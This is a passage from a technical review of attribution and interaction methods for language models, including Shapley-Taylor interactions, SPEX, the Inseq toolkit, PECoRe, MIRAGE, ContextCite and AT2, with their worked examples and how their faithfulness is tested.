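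In his doctoral thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet (2024) accepted that success on toy grammars need not carry over to real language. He then derived a grammar of more than 2 million rules from automatically parsed English text and trained language models on sentences it generates. This keeps the advantage of a known grammar while bringing the task much closer to real language.

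### Syntax and idioms in GPT-2 and BERT

Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, did control for distance. They measured how pairs of tokens in Wikipedia text interact when GPT-2 or BERT predicts another token. Their measure, which they call the Shapley-Taylor index, takes the interaction once, with all the other tokens present, instead of averaging over different sets of tokens. It then divides the interaction by the size of the intact output. In the two-token example, this gives (5 − 2 − 1 + 0)/5 = 0.4. The calculation needs only four runs of the model per pair, but it misses interactions that appear only when other words are absent. They also take the length of a vector with one interaction for each word the model could predict, so the measure cannot distinguish cooperation from redundancy.

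Distance had the largest effect. In both models, interactions were weaker when the two tokens were farther apart and when they were farther from the predicted token. Singhvi and colleagues then compared word pairs at the same distances and counted the dependency links between the words in each pair. Wherever they found a statistically significant correlation, words with fewer links between them interacted more strongly. The correlations were stronger in BERT, especially for words far apart in the sentence.

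Idioms gave a similar contrast. The words of an idiom such as "break a leg" mean something together that they do not mean separately, so they should interact strongly. In BERT they interacted more than average pairs at all distances, but in GPT-2 mainly at larger distances. Singhvi and colleagues conclude that BERT's interactions are more explicitly hierarchical than GPT-2's.

This is better evidence for syntax than the RoBERTa scores, because nearness alone cannot produce it. But it depends on a single baseline, the padding token, which normally fills empty space rather than appearing in the middle of a sentence. The token may affect the two models differently, so part of the contrast between them could come from the replacement.

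### Interactions in longer texts

Exact interaction indices take as much computation as exact Shapley values, so Jumelet and Zuidema limited their English sentences to 14 tokens, which already have 16,384 subsets. Kang and colleagues report that earlier approximations reached about 20 inputs, while their own method, SPEX, can handle about 1,000.

SPEX assumes that interactions are sparse, so that only a few of the possible ones have much effect on the output. It masks many combinations of words in a pattern borrowed from error-correcting codes, then works backwards from the outputs to find the strong interactions. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found that most interactions in language models are close to zero. SPEX can fail when interactions are not sparse.

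An example from Kang and colleagues shows what interactions can add. They gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1 per cent of the time. Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a four-way interaction between those words, "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the usual version of the puzzle, and the interaction is consistent with that explanation but does not test it.

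SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for a 100-word text. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces that number about tenfold. It trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the language model's output from which words are present, and extracts the interactions from the trees. This works because when several words interact strongly, smaller groups of those words usually do too. Butler and colleagues call this pattern hierarchical, but it concerns subsets of words and does not imply that the model builds a syntactic tree.

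ProxySPEX was tested on two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, among others, by measuring how well its interactions predicted the output for randomly masked texts. Its predictions were about 15 to 25 per cent better than those of a linear model with one weight per input.

Interactions computed from the trees may differ from those in the model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) adds an estimated correction for this difference. The resulting method, ProxySHAP, had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. However, the correction becomes noisier with more inputs and larger interacting groups. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, so interactions in most texts must still be estimated from the trees alone.

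All these advances are in estimating interactions after someone has chosen what replaces an absent word. SPEX and ProxySPEX use a mask token and measure faithfulness by accuracy on masked texts. A high score therefore shows that the method has captured how the model responds to masks. For the bracket model, that could mean finding six equal interactions and missing the pairs. Kang et al. and Butler et al. evaluated their methods on sentiment, question answering and images, not grammar. The closest they come to testing structure is a question-answering task in which annotators had marked the sentences needed for each answer. SPEX matched those annotations better than older interaction methods did, and in one text of 128 sentences its strongest three-way interaction joined exactly the three sentences the annotators had marked.

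## What does the Inseq toolkit compute, and how does it differ from other toolkits?

Most of the experiments described so far explain one prediction per text, such as a masked verb or a sentiment label. A model that writes a translation or an answer predicts one token at a time, so each generated token needs its own list of attribution scores. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus et al., 2023) introduced a Python library for computing these lists, developed mainly in Groningen with collaborators in Amsterdam and Germany.

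Generated text is harder to attribute than a class label because each prediction also depends on the tokens the model has already written. In *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit*, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that continues "To innovate one should" with "think outside the box". The model relies on "innovate" to begin the idiom, giving "think" a probability of only 0.5, and then relies increasingly on the idiom's earlier words. Each generated token therefore has to be added to the inputs before the next one is attributed.

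Another difficulty is that the model chooses from a large vocabulary instead of a few labels, so it is harder to tell which alternatives an explanation should rule out. The computation also grows with the length of the output. Integrated gradients with 300 steps, a setting Sarti and colleagues use in one example, needs 3,000 gradient calculations for a translation of ten tokens.

### One translation through Inseq

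Inseq takes its models from Transformers, a library of language models, and most of its attribution methods from Captum, a general library for explaining neural networks. In one example, Sarti and colleagues translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch with M2M-100, a multilingual model with 418 million parameters.

1. The user loads the model together with an attribution method, here input × gradient.
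2. Inseq lets the model generate a translation. The user can also supply one, and Inseq then forces the model to produce it token by token.
3. The user chooses the score to explain. This can be the probability of each generated token, the entropy (how uncertain the model is about the next token) or the difference in probability between two alternatives.
4. For each generated token, Inseq attributes this score to the source tokens and, if the user wants, to the Dutch tokens generated so far.
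5. Input × gradient gives every input token a vector of scores, with one number per dimension. Inseq combines these into one score. It can also merge word fragments into words, or words into longer spans such as sentences.

The result is a table of scores. Below, each row explains one generated word, and the last column gives the probability of that word.

| Generated word | The | teacher | loses | her | job | De | leraar | verliest | zijn | Probability |
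|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 | – | – | – | – | 0.69 |
| leraar | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | – | – | – | 0.28 |
| verliest | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | – | – | 0.35 |
| zijn | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.18 | – | 0.65 |
| baan | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

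The scores in each row are shares, but they add up to less than 1, probably because the published table leaves out special tokens such as the one that sets the target language.

The translation is wrong, because "zijn" means "his". Sarti and colleagues point out that "teacher" contributed little to this word (0.03), while the preceding word "verliest" (0.18) and the masculine noun "leraar" (0.13) contributed more. They suggest that the model has a strong prior preference for masculine forms. However, "her" has the highest score in the row (0.21), even though it should have prevented the mistake. Its score may be high because it led the model to write a possessive pronoun, whatever the pronoun's gender. Attributing the probability of "zijn" cannot separate the choice of a pronoun from the choice of its gender.

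They also forced the model to use "leerkracht", a gender-neutral word for teacher, followed by the correct pronoun "haar". The probability of "haar" was 0.20 higher than with "leraar", and the noun's score for "haar" was 0.18 higher. The score of "her" was 0.10 lower, which is hard to interpret because a larger share for one word leaves less for the others. Sarti and colleagues conclude from this example that translation models tend to use their inputs sequentially instead of relying on context, but one sentence is too little evidence for such a general claim.

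### Why "he" and not "she"?

Contrastive attribution, which Yin and Neubig introduced for language models in 2022, removes what two alternatives have in common. Inseq's *Intepretability for Sequence Generation Models*, the project's current package page, illustrates it with GPT-2 and the sentence "The manager went home because he was sick". To explain why the model preferred "he" to "she", Inseq attributes the difference between their probabilities. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients:

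∇(p(he) − p(she)) = ∇p(he) − ∇p(she)

In an invented example, "because" has an input × gradient score of 0.30 for "he" and 0.28 for "she", while "manager" has 0.20 for "he" and 0.02 for "she". An ordinary attribution of "he" ranks "because" first, even though "because" makes either pronoun likely. Contrastive attribution subtracts each word's score for "she" from its score for "he", which gives 0.02 for "because" and 0.18 for "manager". It therefore ranks "manager" first, as the word that favours "he" over "she" more.

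How informative a contrastive explanation is depends on the alternative word chosen for comparison. For the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", comparing "barking" with "crying" should highlight "dog", as Sarti and colleagues explain, because both words fit the grammar. Comparing "barking" with "bark" should instead highlight "from", which requires the "-ing" form. A model can also write a word for reasons that no single comparison reveals.

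### Gender bias in translation

In the first of their two case studies, Sarti and colleagues looked at how a MarianMT model translates the Turkish pronoun "o", which can mean "he", "she" or "it", into English. They put 49 occupations into the sentence "O bir …" ("He/She is a …") and translated the resulting sentences. The model used "she" in only five translations and never used a gender-neutral form.

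They first asked whether the scores for the English pronoun were related to how far each occupation is from an equal split between men and women, according to US labour statistics. They then forced the model to write both "he" and "she", subtracted one set of scores from the other, and compared the differences with the percentage of women in the occupation. The table shows the rank correlations, with asterisks marking the statistically significant ones.

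| Method | Imbalance: Turkish pronoun | Imbalance: occupation | He against she: Turkish pronoun | He against she: occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.16 | 0.25* | 0.23* | −0.00 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Input × gradient | −0.11 | 0.22* | 0.22* | −0.01 |

According to two of the three methods, the model relied somewhat more on the occupation when it was strongly associated with one gender. Integrated gradients, the third method, showed no such effect. The clearest result, a correlation of −0.44* between the percentage of women and the difference in probability between the two pronouns, did not require attribution. Sarti and colleagues present the study as a demonstration, not a definitive analysis of bias.

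Subtracting two tokens' final attribution scores is also different from attributing the difference in their probabilities. Suppose an input token's vector of scores is (3, 0) for "he" and (0, 3) for "she". Both vectors have length 3, so subtracting the lengths gives 0. The vector for the difference is (3, −3), which has a length of about 4.2. Subtracting the lengths can therefore give 0 for an input token that strongly affects the choice between the two words.

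### Locating facts in GPT-2

The second case study was a search for the layers where the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the city of the Eiffel Tower. Meng and colleagues had studied this in 2022 with a form of activation patching. They corrupted the model's representation of the subject, restored the original activations at one place at a time, and measured how far the probability of "Paris" recovered. The recovery was marked at the last token in the final layers, and also at an earlier site at the last token of the subject.

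Sarti and colleagues replaced the patching with a gradient. For each layer and token, they multiplied the internal activation by the gradient of p(Paris) − p(Rome), then averaged the results over 1,000 factual statements. They call this contrastive attribution tracing. It needs only one forward and one backward pass, whereas patching needs a new run for every place tested.

The averaged map closely resembles Meng and colleagues' map, but Sarti and colleagues do not quantify the similarity. They also acknowledge that their method lacks the causal guarantees of patching. The result makes gradients attractive for a first search through a large model, but it does not show that the map for any one fact is correct.

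### Other toolkits

Jaap Jumelet released an earlier Amsterdam library, diagNNose, in 2020. It mainly extracts and analyses a language model's internal activations, for example with probes, and its attributions build on contextual decomposition. Inseq has a narrower purpose but more attribution methods. The table compares Inseq with other toolkits, largely as Sarti and colleagues described them in 2023 and 2024.

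| Toolkit | Main use | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Inseq | attribution for many texts and methods | most encoder-decoder and decoder models in Transformers |
| Captum | general attribution library | supported, but models may need extra code |
| LIT | interactive analysis of whole datasets | supported, but Transformers models need extra code |
| Ecco | interactive pictures of a model's internals | supported |
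| ferret | comparing and evaluating explanations | not supported in 2023 |

One toolkit's developers wrote these descriptions, and the other toolkits may have changed since. The difference from ferret is important because Inseq computes attributions without testing whether they are faithful. Inseq's developers planned to connect the two libraries to allow such tests, but the current package page lists none.

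Inseq can return scores for single dimensions, tokens, words or spans, and some of its methods can also score intermediate layers. It can load models in 8-bit or 4-bit precision to save memory. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*, attributing text from GPT-2 XL in 8-bit precision takes less than 6 GB of GPU memory. Most of the methods require access to the model's weights or internal vectors, so users can't apply them to models that companies offer only through a text interface.

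### Inseq in 2026

The latest version listed by piwheels' *inseq* is 0.7.1, from 6 March 2026. Version 0.7.0 came out a month earlier, almost 22 months after 0.6.0. beam's *Is inseq-team/inseq still actively maintained?* (2026) dates the last code change to 25 April and counts 13 contributors. The project depends heavily on one contributor, Gabriele Sarti. Ecosyste.ms' *inseq*, whose figures predate the latest releases, credits him with 92 proposed changes and nobody else with more than two.

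Version 0.7.1 supports twelve attribution methods:

- **Gradients:** saliency, input × gradient, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP (an approximation of Shapley values), integrated gradients and two variants of it.
- **Internal scores:** raw attention.
- **Changes to the input or the model:** occlusion (the same idea as blank-out), value zeroing, LIME and ReAGent. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered texts. ReAGent replaces tokens with plausible alternatives from a language model, which avoids the odd inputs that blank-out creates.

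In 2023, Sarti and colleagues planned to add attention rollout, attention flow and GlobEnc to Inseq, but none is on its current list of methods. A separate command, which the next section explains, finds the parts of a context that a generated text relied on.

### What passes from the toolkit into its users' results

A common toolkit makes results easier to compare because two studies can use the same code for the same method. The package page lists about twenty publications that use Inseq, on subjects from dialogue to chemical reactions. But scores from the same command can measure different things, depending on the method. Researchers can use input × gradient to explain a model's preference for "he" over "she", but they can't use Inseq's version of value zeroing for this kind of contrastive question about the output, because it measures context mixing.

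Many studies also inherit a toolkit's default settings, including the important one for turning a token's vector of scores into a single number. Before version 0.3.3, released in January 2023, Inseq added up the numbers in each vector and then rescaled the totals. Version 0.3.3 changed the default for gradient-based methods to the vector's length divided by the sum of all the lengths. If the vectors for two tokens are (3, −4) and (2, 2), their totals are −1 and 4, but their lengths are 5 and about 2.8, so the second token scores higher under the old default and the first scores higher under the new one.

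| Default | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, rescaled | −0.24 | 0.97 |
| Length, as a share | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The choice reverses the ranking and removes the minus sign. Integrated gradients loses one of its main attractions, which is that its scores add up to the change in the output. The loss of the sign is more serious with contrastive attribution. When a model writes "is" and not "are" after "the key to the cabinets", "key" should favour "is" and "cabinets" may favour "are", but both get positive scores. The scores show which words affected the model's choice but not in which direction. Users who need the direction have to combine the numbers in a different way.

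In the release notes on Ecosyste.ms, the developers justify the change by citing tests by Bastings and colleagues in which vector length gave faithful results for transformers. Those tests were on text classification, so they are weaker support for using length to explain generated text, and length still omits direction.

Inseq originally averaged raw attention over all heads in the final layer by default. In Abnar and Zuidema's agreement model, raw attention agreed with blank-out much less in the last layer than in the first, so a study that used this default may have underrated raw attention.

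Errors in the code can spread in the same way. Inseq's changelog after version 0.6.0 includes two relevant fixes. One is for value zeroing, which had failed on models such as Gemma that use a common fast implementation of attention by default. The other is for raw attention, where some zeros had turned into missing values. The next release came out in February 2026, so people who installed the standard version between the two releases would have had neither fix. The developers ask users to name the specific release in their publications, and readers also need to know how those users combined the scores.

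## How can we tell which context a translation or an answer relied on?

French uses *elles* for "they" when everyone in the group is female and *ils* when the group includes a man. The correct translation of "Are they at the hotel?" therefore depends on who "they" are, which may be clear only from an earlier sentence. If that sentence is about two sisters, the correct translation is "Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?". Without that sentence, a model may write "Ils sont à l'hôtel ?".

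Inseq can attribute *elles* to the words that came before it, but someone first has to notice that *elles* is the word to explain, which is easy in a test sentence but much harder in a long translation. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) automated both steps in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*. Their method, PECoRe (Plausibility Evaluation of Context Reliance), finds the output tokens that depend on the context and then traces each of them to particular context tokens. Inseq's `attribute-context` command generalizes the method to other kinds of generated text.

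### The two steps of PECoRe

The model first translates the sentence with its context. PECoRe then removes the context and forces the model to produce the same translation again, token by token. Two free translations would be hard to compare, because they may differ in word order, as the two French questions above do. At each position i there are now two probability distributions over the vocabulary, P_ctx with the context and P_no-ctx without it. The best-performing version of PECoRe measures the difference between them by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

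mᵢ = Σ_w P_ctx(w) · ln(P_ctx(w) / P_no-ctx(w))

In an invented example, the model gives *elles* a probability of 0.8 and *ils* 0.2 after "Sont-" with the context, but 0.1 and 0.9 without it. The divergence is 0.8 × ln 8 + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. It would be close to zero for a word such as "hôtel", which the current sentence already determines. In the main tests, PECoRe treats a token as context-sensitive if its score is at least one standard deviation above the average for the sentence.

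The second step uses contrastive attribution to explain each context-sensitive token. One version scores the context token cⱼ by the length of a gradient:

aⱼ = ‖∇ⱼ (P_ctx(yᵢ) − P_no-ctx(yᵢ))‖

Taken literally, this formula isn't contrastive. The second probability comes from a run without the context, so changing cⱼ cannot affect it and its gradient is zero. What remains is the ordinary gradient for *elles*. The other version takes the gradient of the KL divergence, which works out as

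∇ⱼ mᵢ = Σ_w ln(P_ctx(w) / P_no-ctx(w)) · ∇ⱼ P_ctx(w)

This weights each word's gradient by how much the context changed that word's probability. In the example, *elles* has a weight of 2.08 and *ils* a weight of −1.50, so the scores do explain the change of pronoun. A threshold like the one in the first step then selects the context tokens that count as cues.

### Tests on English–French translation

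Sarti and colleagues needed translations in which people had marked both the context-sensitive words and their cues. They used 250 subtitle translations with ambiguous pronouns from the SCAT collection and 400 constructed examples from DiscEval-MT. Half of the constructed examples concern pronouns and the rest ambiguous words. For instance, "Hand me that bow" needs the French word *arc* after a sentence about shooting and *ruban* after one about wrapping a present.

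They tested two sizes of OpusMT, a translation model for a single language pair, and mBART-50, which covers 50 target languages. Ordinary translation models work one sentence at a time, so the researchers trained all three further on texts with up to four preceding sentences, and then on 11,000 examples with ambiguous pronouns. The table shows the percentage of translations in which the larger OpusMT model chose the right word.

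| Test sentences | Right before training | Right after training | Right only when it had the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns in subtitles | 16 | 83 | 58 |
| Pronouns in constructed examples | 41 | 68 | 31 |
| Ambiguous words in constructed examples | 31 | 38 | 10 |

More than half of the correct pronouns in the constructed examples were also correct without the context, because the model's default happened to be right. The default was often the masculine pronoun or the most common meaning of a word. A correct translation is therefore weak evidence that the model used the cue. Sarti and colleagues reported separate results for the sentences that needed the context.

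For the first step, they compared the words each method selected with the marked words. KL divergence matched or beat two measures based only on the probability of the model's chosen word. Those two measures worked well on sentences that needed the context but less well on the full sets. The context's share of the total gradient did badly, so high attribution to the context does not mean that a particular word depends on it.

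Some of PECoRe's apparent errors came from gaps in the annotation. In one subtitle, the model translated "your chest" with the formal *votre* because the earlier lines were formal. PECoRe correctly flagged *votre*, but the annotators had marked only pronouns whose gender was ambiguous, so this counted as a mistake.

The researchers then tested the second step in two ways, starting either from the marked words or from the words the first step had selected. Agreement with the annotators was lower with the selected words, because words the first step missed got no cues and words it wrongly selected added cues of their own. Agreement fell more for the two sets of pronouns, which resembled the models' training data. A method may therefore look better in tests where it is given the word to explain than it would in use.

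The two gradient versions held up best, although their scores varied a lot between sentences. Raw attention from the head that did best on each dataset lost the most when the first step supplied the words. All methods found cues more easily in models given only the earlier English sentences than in models also given the earlier French translations.

These scores measure plausibility, because the standard is what people marked. PECoRe's value for faithfulness is easier to judge from its results on unmarked text, where it linked several errors to causes that nobody had thought to test:

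- An mBART-50 model turned a rugby score of "26-00" into "26:00", apparently copying the format of "10:00" in the previous sentence. Without the context it wrote "26".
- OpusMT referred to a king and a princess as *elles*, and PECoRe traced the pronoun to a "mob of market women" in the previous sentence.
- The same mBART-50 model had already mistranslated "reindeer" as *renards* (foxes) in another text. It repeated the error in the next sentence, where without context it chose the correct *rennes*.

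In all three cases the error was absent from the translation without context, so the context caused it. It is less certain that the gradient scores identified the right cue, and removing only "10:00" or *renards* would have been a simple way to check.

### Citations for answers from retrieved documents

Many question-answering systems search for relevant documents and give them to a language model along with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Readers want to know which document each part of the answer came from. In *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) adapted PECoRe to this problem and called the result MIRAGE.

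MIRAGE uses KL divergence to find the answer tokens that depend on the documents. For each of them, it finds the word that the model would have chosen without the documents, y′ᵢ, and scores every document token by

aⱼ = ‖∇ⱼ (p(yᵢ) − p(y′ᵢ))‖

Both probabilities now come from the run with the documents, which makes the score properly contrastive. MIRAGE keeps either the three highest-scoring tokens or the top 5 per cent, and cites the documents that contain them. The citations for a sentence are all the documents cited for its tokens.

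The usual alternatives are entailment checking, which uses a separate model to test whether a document implies the answer, and self-citation, in which the language model is prompted to add citations as it writes.

The first test of MIRAGE used short answers to factual questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. Annotators had judged whether each document supported the answer. Because gradients explain only what a model does in a particular run, Qi and colleagues kept only the 1,144 of 4,720 test examples for which they could get the original model to reproduce its answer. The table gives the average agreement with the annotators when MIRAGE keeps the top 5 per cent of tokens.

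| Method | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| Entailment model, original languages | 68.0 |
| Entailment model, texts translated into English | 84.2 |
| MIRAGE, threshold set without annotated examples | 83.4 |
| MIRAGE, threshold set on 142 annotated examples | 86.7 |

MIRAGE did about as well as an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, without needing a translation system. Stronger checkers did better on the full dataset, where the researchers forced the model to produce the annotated answers. MIRAGE reached 82.7 per cent there without annotated examples and 86.9 with them, while entailment models trained for this purpose reached up to 92.2 and Google's PaLM 2 reached 94.1.

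The second test used longer answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with five documents per question. Zephyr and Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters, wrote answers with their own citations. Qi and colleagues removed these citations and used MIRAGE to add new ones to the same answers. They then scored both sets of citations with an entailment model. Recall measures how often the cited documents together support a sentence, and precision falls when a citation adds nothing to that support.

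| Model | Citations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | self-citation | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr | MIRAGE | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama 2 | self-citation | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 2 | MIRAGE | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

Most of MIRAGE's advantage is in recall. In a preliminary check, the models left 54.5 and 62.4 per cent of their sentences without a citation, and an uncited sentence scores zero. The comparison therefore partly measures how well two models from 2023 followed instructions, and it is little evidence about models that developers have since trained to cite. When the prompt did not ask for citations, MIRAGE's F1 scores fell to 34.1 and 20.6. Qi and colleagues suggest that these answers relied less on the documents.

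### Support, use and difference

Both tests measured whether the documents MIRAGE cited supported the answers, but MIRAGE's scores are meant to show which documents the model used. A citation could also mean that the answer would have been different without the document. One of these claims can be true while another is false, as the following cases show.

| What happened | Does the document support the claim? | Did the model use it? | Would the answer have differed without it? |
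|---|---|---|---|
| The model misread the document | no | yes | probably |
| The model copied a date that another document also gives | yes | yes | no |
| The model answered from memory and ignored the document | yes | no | no |
| The document made the model more likely to write a name | not necessarily | yes | perhaps |

The last case occurred in MIRAGE's results, where an answer began "According to a report from Science ABC" and explained how many passengers usually turn up for a flight. Two documents had "Science ABC" in their titles, and MIRAGE cited both, although only one contained the figures. The extra citation may be right that the model used the second document, but a reader who followed it to check the figures would not find them there.

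In another example from Qi and colleagues, a language model answered that people can *prevent* false alarms by entering a code on the keypad, but according to the document, the code *stops* an alarm that has already gone off. The entailment model and self-citation both cited this document. MIRAGE cited nothing, which the researchers count as correct because the document does not support the claim. But the language model may well have taken the code and the keypad from that document and misread what the code does, in which case a method for finding the documents a model used should have cited it. The researchers could have tested this by removing the document and checking whether the probability of the sentence fell.

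The threshold is one possible reason for the missing citation. It is relative to the average score for the answer, so a sentence that depends on a document can still get no citation if other sentences depend on the documents more.

### Measuring the effect of removal

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, drew a similar line between sources that support a statement and sources that caused the model to write it. They defined causes by removal, which means that if a part of the context led to a statement, the statement should become less likely without it. Their method removes random sets of sentences from the context and records the probability p of the original statement each time. It then fits a linear model:

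ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is absent, and the weight wᵢ is that sentence's attribution score. ContextCite uses LASSO regression, which sets most weights to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it keeps the number of runs low. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

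Effects do not simply add up when sentences repeat each other. Suppose two sentences give the same date, and the model states it with a probability of 0.95 if it sees at least one of them and 0.20 if it sees neither. Blank-out would score both as zero. A linear model of the log-odds, fitted to all four combinations, gives each sentence a weight of about 2.2, which correctly shows that both matter. But it also wrongly predicts that removing only one of them would lower the probability. ContextCite's scores describe average effects over many reduced contexts, which can differ from the effect of deleting one sentence from the full context.

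Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two question-answering datasets and one news summary dataset, with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They measured how far the probability of a statement fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the sum of the scores predicted the effect of random removals, as a rank correlation. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat average attention, gradients, similarity of meaning and removing one sentence at a time. Average attention came close to it on Llama but did badly on Phi.

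The second measure favours ContextCite, which learns to predict the effects of random removals, over methods that are not trained on them. The first is fairer, though it also measures importance by the effect of removal. No method in this comparison, including the gradient method, reproduced both steps of MIRAGE. The two teams worked at the same time and used different measures, so their results do not show which method is more accurate.

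ContextCite's scores also helped Llama-3-8B check its own answers. The model judged their correctness better when it saw only the highest-scoring sentences than when it saw the whole context. Here, finding what the model used helped to establish whether its claims had support. ContextCite can also trace malicious instructions hidden in a document (see the later discussion of safety).

### Learning to predict removal from attention

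ContextCite has to run the model many times for every new answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoided this by learning once, for each model, which attention heads are informative. Their method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), scores a source s by

score(s) = Σ θ_lh · A_lh(s)

where A_lh(s) is the attention that head h in layer l pays to the source, averaged over the generated tokens, and θ_lh is a trained coefficient. The training data are random removals like ContextCite's, on a set of example texts. Once the coefficients are known, the score for a new text needs only attention weights that the model has already computed.

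One of their examples shows why the coefficients help. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the field goals in an American football game, a head in layer 19 attended to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated words. A plain average mixes these heads together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 performed on par with methods that repeat the removals for every example, with several times less computation, even on models where average attention was inaccurate. Attention weights can therefore be useful for attribution once removals have shown which heads to trust, but the same coefficients may not suit a very different kind of text.

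*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea from text to images. Its method, vStream, scores regions of an image while a model is still writing out its reasoning. vStream learned its coefficients from 2,000 examples in about four and a half hours on one GPU. The table shows average results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking over five kinds of task.

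| Method | Correlation with random removals | Fall in log-probability without the top five regions | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP (relevance propagation) | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| TAM (token activation maps) | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

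Random scores probably reach 0.31 because any list of positive scores predicts that removing more of the image does more harm. Average attention does only slightly better than random scores. vStream's main advantage is speed. It is about 80 to 117 times as fast as the three best older methods, but only slightly more accurate.

All of these methods need at least the probabilities the model assigns to a chosen text. For models that return only text, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, trained a separate network on a model's prompts and responses. It learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, and a second network uses this to select the prompt sentences that best fit a given response sentence. Rezaee and colleagues describe the approach as observational. A prompt sentence can fit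 a response well without having influenced it, so the result is better evidence that the sentence is relevant than that the model used it.

| Method | Computation for a new answer | Access |
|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | two forward passes, plus one backward pass per context-sensitive token | weights |
| ContextCite | 32 or more forward passes | probability of a given text |
| AT2 | a weighted sum of existing attention weights, after training for each model | attention weights |
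| Rezaee and colleagues | one pass through a small network, after training for each model | text only |

If a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, MIRAGE needs as much computation as 32 forward passes to explain 15 tokens. It can take less computation than ContextCite for short answers but not for long ones, especially because ContextCite's runs use shortened contexts and it can reuse one set of runs for every sentence of an answer. Qi and colleagues suggest replacing MIRAGE's gradients with attention rollout or value zeroing to reduce computation. However, as Sarti and colleagues point out, neither method's scores depend on which word the model predicts, so neither is contrastive.

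### When the model already knows the answer

Removing the context reveals little when it repeats something the model learned in training. Suppose a document gives 1889 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened, and the model writes "1889" with a probability of 0.97 with the document and 0.95 without it. PECoRe and MIRAGE would probably not flag the year, and ContextCite would give the document a low score. These results correctly reflect that the model would have given the same answer without the document. They don't show whether the model read the year in the document or recalled it, because either would produce the same two probabilities.

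Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect ContextCite to attribute a statement to no part of the context when the model relied on its training. But a missing citation doesn't prove that the model ignored the document, because the model may have used it and still been able to produce the statement from training alone. Either way, the document is a good citation for a reader who wants to verify the year, and entailment checking would find it.

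MIRAGE's second step has a related gap. Suppose the documents raise the probability of "1889" from 0.50 to 0.99, but the model would have chosen it without them. The KL divergence is large enough for the first step to flag the year. But yᵢ and y′ᵢ in the second step's formula are the same word, so the difference between their probabilities is zero and every document token scores zero. PECoRe's KL version still gives useful scores here because it compares whole distributions instead of two chosen words.

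When a document agrees with what the model learned in training, changing the document is more informative than removing it. If someone replaces 1889 with 1899 and the model's answer changes to match, the model can take the year from the document even though it learned a different one in training. This doesn't prove that it took the year from the original document.

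## How is faithfulness tested, and why do the tests disagree?

The correct attribution for a trained language model is unknown, so every test of faithfulness compares a method's scores with another method's scores, the model's behaviour on altered texts, or a rule that the researcher already knows.

| Test | What a good score shows | How a bad explanation could earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with another attribution method | The two methods rank the tokens alike | Both methods make the same mistake |
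| Blank-out | The high-scoring tokens matter when removed one at a time | It highlights tokens whose absence makes the text odd |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | The prediction needs the selected tokens, or survives with them alone | The model would make the same prediction from almost any fragment |
| Cue words in controlled sentences | The scores point to the word that determines the right answer | A grammar parser could find that word without using the model |
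| Models with a known rule | The method recovers this rule from this model | The method works only for rules this simple |
| Counterfactual edits | Rewriting the high-scoring words changes the prediction | It highlights places where an editor can easily insert new evidence |

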